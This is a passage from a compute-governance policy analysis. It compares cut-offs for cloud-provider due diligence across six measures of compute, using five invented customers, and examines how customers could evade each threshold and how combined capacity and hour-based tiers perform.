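The table compares the five invented customers in every unit. It covers only the chips each one rented from this provider, so it leaves out the other half of E's project. Operations are calculated from the chips' peak 16-bit speeds. Spend uses AWS's prepaid prices for all five customers, $5.97 an hour for an H100 and $10.58 for a B200, so discounts and payment dates don't affect it. Peak capacity is in total processing performance (TPP), the score used in export controls.

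| Customer | Accelerator-hours (millions) | H100-equivalent hours (millions) | Operations at full peak (10<sup>25</sup>) | Operations at 35% of peak (10<sup>25</sup>) | Spend at AWS's prices ($ millions) | Peak capacity (millions of TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.0 | 23.0 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 138 | 253 |
| B | 17.5 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 105 | 32 |
| C | 35.0 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 4.4 | 209 | 63 |
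| D | 10.1 | 22.9 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 107 | 252 |
| E | 11.5 | 11.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 69 | 127 |

By accelerator-hours, the order from largest to smallest is C, A, B, E, D. By peak capacity, A and D are nearly tied for first, followed by E, C and B. D rises from last place because each of its B200s counts as 2.27 H100s. C and B fall because they accumulated their hours over a year, and peak capacity doesn't depend on rental length. E passes both because it held more chips, though for only 60 days.

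The other four columns rank the customers C, A, D, B, E, so the six columns contain only three different rankings. D is barely ahead of B by spend, because AWS charges 1.77 times as much for a B200 as for an H100.

### One cut-off in each column

Suppose a customer above a cut-off goes into the top due diligence tier and gets full identity and purpose checks. Each cut-off in the next table is about 13% below A's figure, so A is always in the top tier. Customers A, D and E are doing large-scale training, so a rule meant to find training should pick out those three.

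| Unit | Cut-off | Customers above it | Training customers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | 20 million | A, C | D, E |
| H100-equivalent hours | 20 million | A, C, D | E |
| Operations at full peak | 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | A, C, D | E |
| Operations at 35% of peak | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | A, C, D | E |
| Spend at AWS's prices | $120 million | A, C | D, E |
| Peak capacity | 220 million TPP | A, D | E |

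C's total is larger than A's in hours, spend and operations estimated this way, so any cut-off on one of these units that includes A also includes C. Including C is a mistake if the tier is meant to find training. If the tier is meant to limit access to compute, C belongs in it, and the capacity cut-off wrongly leaves it out.

E falls below the cut-off in every unit, as it has only half of A's total at this provider. Lowering the cut-offs enough to include A, D and E would also bring in B and C for every unit except capacity. With capacity, any cut-off between 63 million and 127 million TPP would include only the three training customers.

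This makes capacity look like a better measure than it is, because all three training customers finished in 60 days and neither of the others had a large cluster. A chatbot service running on 16,000 H100s would have the same capacity as A, and a developer that trained A's model on 4,000 H100s over 240 days would have the same capacity as C.

A false alarm also does more harm under some rules than others. An honest customer can pass an identity check quickly, but under the US export rule of November 2026, a data center that gives companies from the listed places more than 12 million TPP needs a license, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case. Even B's capacity is more than two and a half times that threshold.

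Some dangerous projects would fall below even a lower cut-off. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modeled on real cases, assuming that the attackers used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, a type of Nvidia chip from 2017, would provide enough computing power for the highest estimate of any campaign, and in 16-bit arithmetic they are only slightly faster than one H100.

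Puri then measured five ordinary jobs, including protein structure prediction, the transcription of customer calls and the training of a recommendation engine. Each needed more compute than any of the simulated campaigns. A cut-off low enough to find the campaigns would therefore also put hospitals, call centers and online shops in the top tier. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such small models can carry out these campaigns, but expects that they will soon be able to if they can't already. A tier based on compute volume is unsuitable for detecting this kind of misuse, whichever unit it uses.

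### Changing the assumed utilization

The assumed utilization affects only one column of the comparison, but the effect is large. The next table keeps the cut-off at 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and varies the percentage of peak that the provider assumes for every customer.

| Assumed utilization | Customers above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 25% | C |
| 35% | A, C, D |
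| 45% | A, B, C, D |
| 60% | A, B, C, D |

All of these percentages are plausible averages for a large customer, but the number of customers in the top tier ranges from zero to four depending on which one is used. If a regulator set a cut-off in operations without also fixing the percentage, each provider would in effect decide which customers get checked.

Measuring each customer's utilization can change the order. With the counter readings assumed earlier, C drops from first place to third, and only A and D are above the cut-off, as when customers are ranked by capacity. A's place above B is fairly secure, since A would fall below B only if its utilization were under about 15%. C and E are within 2% of each other, so no cut-off could reliably separate them.

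### What it takes to move each number

A is only about 15% above each cut-off, so a modest change could bring it below any of them. The table lists one such change for each unit and what it would cost A at AWS's prepaid prices.

| Unit | Input A controls | What changing it costs A | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-hours | Type of chip | Nothing. The same work on B200s takes 10.1 million hours and saves about $31 million | Machine type on the bill |
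| H100-equivalent hours, or operations at a fixed percentage of peak | Where it buys the hours | About $9 million, if it moves 3.1 million hours to a provider that charges 50% more | The other provider's bills |
| Operations at a declared utilization | The percentage it declares | Nothing. Declaring 30% instead of 35% is enough | Chip counters, or power readings that don't fit the claim |
| Spend as invoiced | Discounts, credits and payment dates | Nothing. A 13% discount is enough | Usage lines, and separate contracts for shares or revenue |
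| Peak capacity | Number of chips and length of rental | About ten days' delay, on 13,800 H100s instead of 16,000 | Allocation log |

Unweighted hours and invoiced spend are the weakest measures, because A can lower them by switching to a new chip type or getting a discount, as any customer would to save money. The provider would see either change in its records but could not tell whether A also meant to reduce its measured volume. Falsely declaring utilization is just as easy, but the chips' counters can show that the declaration is false.

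Weighted hours are harder to move, because A would have to pay another company for the compute. A could avoid slowing down its training run by moving only loosely connected work, such as running experiments or generating synthetic data. That would be enough here, because A needs to move only 13% of its hours.

The further a customer's peak capacity is above the cut-off, the more time it loses by reducing that capacity to stay below it. With a cut-off of 220 million TPP, A loses ten days. With a cut-off of 100 million TPP, A could rent at most about 6,300 H100s and would need 152 days to do the same work, three months longer than on its original cluster. A regulator that wants evasion to cause long delays should therefore set a capacity cut-off well below the capacity of the customers it most wants to find.

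An inspection would reveal most of these changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect cloud providers' customer records, usage logs and system configurations. The logs would show a smaller cluster or a different chip, but an inspector at one provider would not find hours that A had bought from another provider.

Penalties could also deter customers from avoiding the checks. US law makes it a crime to split up bank deposits to avoid a report, and a government could create a similar offense for compute. Prosecutors would have to show that the customer intended to avoid the checks, which would be hard when the change also saved money.

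### Requiring all the measures, or any one of them

Combining the six units does not correct errors that all of them share. If a regulator requires customers to exceed all six cut-offs to enter the top tier, only A qualifies. D is too low by accelerator-hours and spend, C is too low by capacity, and B and E are below every cut-off. If one cut-off is enough, A, C and D qualify. E does not qualify under either rule, because all six units undercount it.

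The six measures are also not all independent. Weighted hours and the two estimates of operations are multiples of one another for these chips, so a customer that exceeds the cut-off for one will normally exceed the cut-offs for the other two.

One rule is easier to evade than the other. If a customer has to exceed every cut-off to be placed in the top tier, it can escape by lowering whichever number is easiest to lower. A could rent B200s, which it might prefer anyway, and drop out of the tier without reducing its compute. If exceeding one cut-off is enough, A has to get below all six, including those that are hardest to lower. This second rule is therefore much harder to evade, but it also flags more customers who have done nothing wrong. Seferis and Fist use both rules when they sort jobs into "training" and "potentially training".

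Published proposals tend to limit both the total number of operations and the number of operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals relevant to international AI agreements. Of the four that give thresholds, three limit both. An activity above a "regulated" threshold needs licensing or monitoring, and one above a "strict" threshold is forbidden.

| Proposal | Regulated total | Regulated speed | Strict total | Strict speed |
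|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10<sup>22</sup> | 16 H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> | None given |
| Miotti | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> per second | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> per second |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> per second | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> per second |

Dividing the regulated total by the regulated speed gives the time that chips running exactly at that speed would take to reach the total. This is 116 days in Aguirre's proposal and about 3.2 years in Miotti's. In Scher's, 16 H100s at their 16-bit peak would take about a week. The speed limit applies to anyone who could reach the total sooner than that, and the total covers slower projects. Miotti's speed limit is therefore much stricter than the total of 10<sup>25</sup>, which adds only projects that take years.

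All five customers exceed both regulated speeds in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals, which equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. A and D also exceed Miotti's strict speed, although neither came near the strict total. E is just below that speed at the 16-bit peak and well above it at the 8-bit peak, so a speed limit has to specify a number format to apply consistently across providers.

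### Capacity at reservation, then weighted hours

A provider could apply the same idea to a customer tier using two measures from its own records. It would check capacity when a customer reserves chips or is allocated them on demand, then add up H100-equivalent hours as the customer uses them. A customer that exceeded either cut-off would go in the top tier. The table uses cut-offs of 100 million TPP, or about 6,300 H100s, and 20 million H100-equivalent hours in any 365 days.

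| Customer | Above 100 million TPP | Reaches 20 million hours | Enters the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Day 53 | When it reserves |
| B | No | No | Never |
| C | No | Day 209 | Day 209 |
| D | Yes | Day 53 | When it reserves |
| E | Yes | No | When it reserves |

The pair gives the provider more time to act. If the provider counted only hours, it would discover on day 53 that A needed full checks, a week before A finished training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers refuse compute above a threshold to customers they have not verified, but a refusal has little effect when a project is nearly over.

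A cut-off based on hours can identify customers that a capacity cut-off would miss. Suppose A rented 6,300 H100s for 152 days to stay below the capacity cut-off. It would reach the limit of 20 million hours on day 133. That is late in the project, but the provider could start the checks at half the limit, which A would reach on day 67. To stay below both cut-offs, A could use no more than about 2,280 H100s, and its training would take about 14 months instead of two.

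The period has to be any 365 days, not a calendar year. Otherwise, a customer could train for 30 days in December and 30 in January, splitting its hours evenly between two years. This would not help A, because its cluster is above the capacity cut-off, but it could help a customer with 6,000 chips.

Using two weighted measures also removes several errors from the comparison. The result no longer depends on how the customer pays, because neither measure uses prices. Neither uses a utilization figure, so customers can't lower their totals by declaring one. Performance weights also correct for D's fast chips, which would otherwise make it look small. TPP still overstates the 16-bit speed of the newest chips.

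C enters the top tier late in the year because the provider counts allocated hours. If the tier is meant to find training, the provider could see from C's power readings that the chips are mostly idle and postpone the full checks. B narrowly stays out. Any service that keeps more than about 2,280 H100s running all year would reach 20 million hours, which costs about $55 million at October 2026 prices. Many such services probably train nothing, so the provider would have to ask them for a declaration.

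The pair identifies E because even half of its project uses a large cluster. If E had split the same project among three providers, each would have supplied about 5,300 H100s, or 84 million TPP, and 7.7 million hours, and all three would have put E in a lower tier. Lowering the capacity cut-off to 80 million TPP would catch that arrangement, but E could then split the project among four providers, so only a declaration or shared reports would reveal the whole project.
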